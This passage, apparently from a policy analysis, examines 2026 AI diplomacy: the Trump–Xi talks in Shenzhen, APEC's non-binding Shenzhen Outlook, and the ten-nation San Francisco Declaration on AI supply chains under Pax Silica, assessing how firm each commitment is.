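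Trade probably mattered too. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Reuters report that trade negotiators were the main coordinators of the two countries' work on AI. According to the analysis, this was practical because those negotiators met often and had a stable channel, but the talks were likely to lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls. The September results included an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from each country, and the governments had agreed to extend a trade truce by two months.

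Both leaders may have agreed to AI talks because they wanted a good relationship to protect the trade truce, and an agreement on AI was an easy way to show that they had one. Issue linkage, with one side accepting AI talks to get something on tariffs, seems less likely because it is hard to see what either government conceded by agreeing to talk. The United States did not offer chips in return either. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

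Trump said after the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails, but in November he announced them. As background to the announcement, KJZZ mentions growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters' opposition to data centres in the midterm elections may also have made him want to look more careful. Both explanations are guesses about his motives, and the change was small because the announcement had no content.

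### What 21 economies adopted in the same city

On the day Trump and Xi met, the leaders of APEC's 21 economies adopted a joint text, according to Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that APEC's work is voluntary and non-binding, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Because APEC, like the G20, works by consensus, the text shows what the US and China would accept together with 19 other economies.

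A few days earlier, China, the host, was seeking a declaration with practical results on several subjects, including AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026). ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that observers expected AI regulation to be one of the two subjects China would promote most, but that the leaders, in a 23-point text, only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" on AI, such as the forum's existing AI initiative.

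The leaders were somewhat more definite about ordinary digital harms. They called on members to deal with data breaches, online fraud and the malicious use of digital technology, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. They also adopted a second text, which Xinhua describes as a statement on jobs (*APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity*, 2026). Few governments would object to preventing fraud or creating jobs.

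This looks like the dilution that Underdal's law would predict, though no draft shows that someone removed a stronger sentence. China wanted results on AI, the United States opposed international governance of it, and both accepted a sentence that requires nothing. But China's public aim was vague enough for a second statement on technology and jobs to satisfy it. Al Bayan also reports that China itself proposed the more modest title "Outlook" instead of "Declaration", which might have been a concession to others or simply the host's choice.

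The bilateral meeting seems to have gone further, covering guardrails and human control of military operations. But APEC is an economic forum that does not normally deal with weapons, so this difference does not show that the other 19 economies held the larger group back. The two leaders also never had to agree on a sentence about guardrails, and might have struggled as much as the 21 economies did if they had tried.

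### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States announced Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of the minerals, chips and other goods that AI depends on. The governments that joined the original Pax Silica Declaration called a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". India joined during the New Delhi summit.

By June 2026 Pax Silica's members included 20 countries and the European Union, according to a list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. At a summit that month, 35 governments signed a broader statement on AI opportunities. Bean thinks the group is well placed to coordinate technology policy but reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves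 out Canada and Mexico.

Ten countries, fewer than half of the members, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The members that did not sign include the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Neither is known to have refused, and the meeting was officially a retreat for founders.

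Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. The signatories declare a "common understanding" of the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure they need to protect. The theft or transfer of sensitive technology, including software, materials and knowledge, would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes the ports, energy systems and communications networks that AI supply chains rely on. The signatories affirm that safeguarding both is "a shared endeavor" and resolve to establish working groups.

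According to a footnote, some participants take "super intelligence" to mean "artificial intelligence". So even ten friendly governments could not agree on what to call the subject, and they recorded their disagreement, much as the G20 recorded the American position on climate in 2017.

### Firmer language on a different subject

The San Francisco signatories used stronger language than the New Delhi signatories, who did not "resolve" to do anything. They also named practices that some governments engage in and would resent seeing mentioned, including economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices", a phrase that American officials commonly use about China. That wording would probably have been removed if China had taken part in the negotiations.

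The declaration's commitments are less firm than its language. It contains no common export rule, list of controlled technologies or deadline. The signatories reaffirm cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", so each can keep its existing policies. The only new action is a promise to set up working groups, and the five proposed groups appear in the State Department's summary rather than in the declaration. By the definition used here, nearly all of these commitments are uncontroversial for the ten governments that signed.

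The declaration's signatories count ports as critical infrastructure, which they want to protect from "undue access, influence, or control". One Chinese state-owned company opened a container terminal in Abu Dhabi in 2018, and another opened one in Haifa in 2021. The declaration would begin to require something difficult if the working groups asked Israel or the Emirates to end such arrangements. For now, both governments can say that a commercial terminal is not undue control.

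Money could also make the commitments more serious. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but reports that it is unclear how the participants will finance, carry out and monitor the work. The participants had signed only weeks earlier, so the lack of results is little evidence of how serious the commitments are.

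China objected to the declaration but could not weaken the text, because nobody had asked it to sign. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, an article in the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation, and that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. China can still make the declaration's aim harder to achieve. It restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, in 2025, and the United States was still trying to restore normal shipments in September 2026.

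The formula of level multiplied by coverage fits this case badly. An agreement on testing frontier models loses a lot if China stays out, because Chinese models would go untested, but including China in an agreement to rely less on Chinese suppliers would defeat its purpose. Like-minded states have found it easier to write firm language about a shared rival than about the risks of their own companies' models. The Seoul leaders' group, which shared six members with the San Francisco signatories, also had no Chinese objection to deal with, but still promised little about safety. One of the five proposed working groups would cover the "security and resilience" of AI, but nothing in the declaration commits that group to testing models before release.
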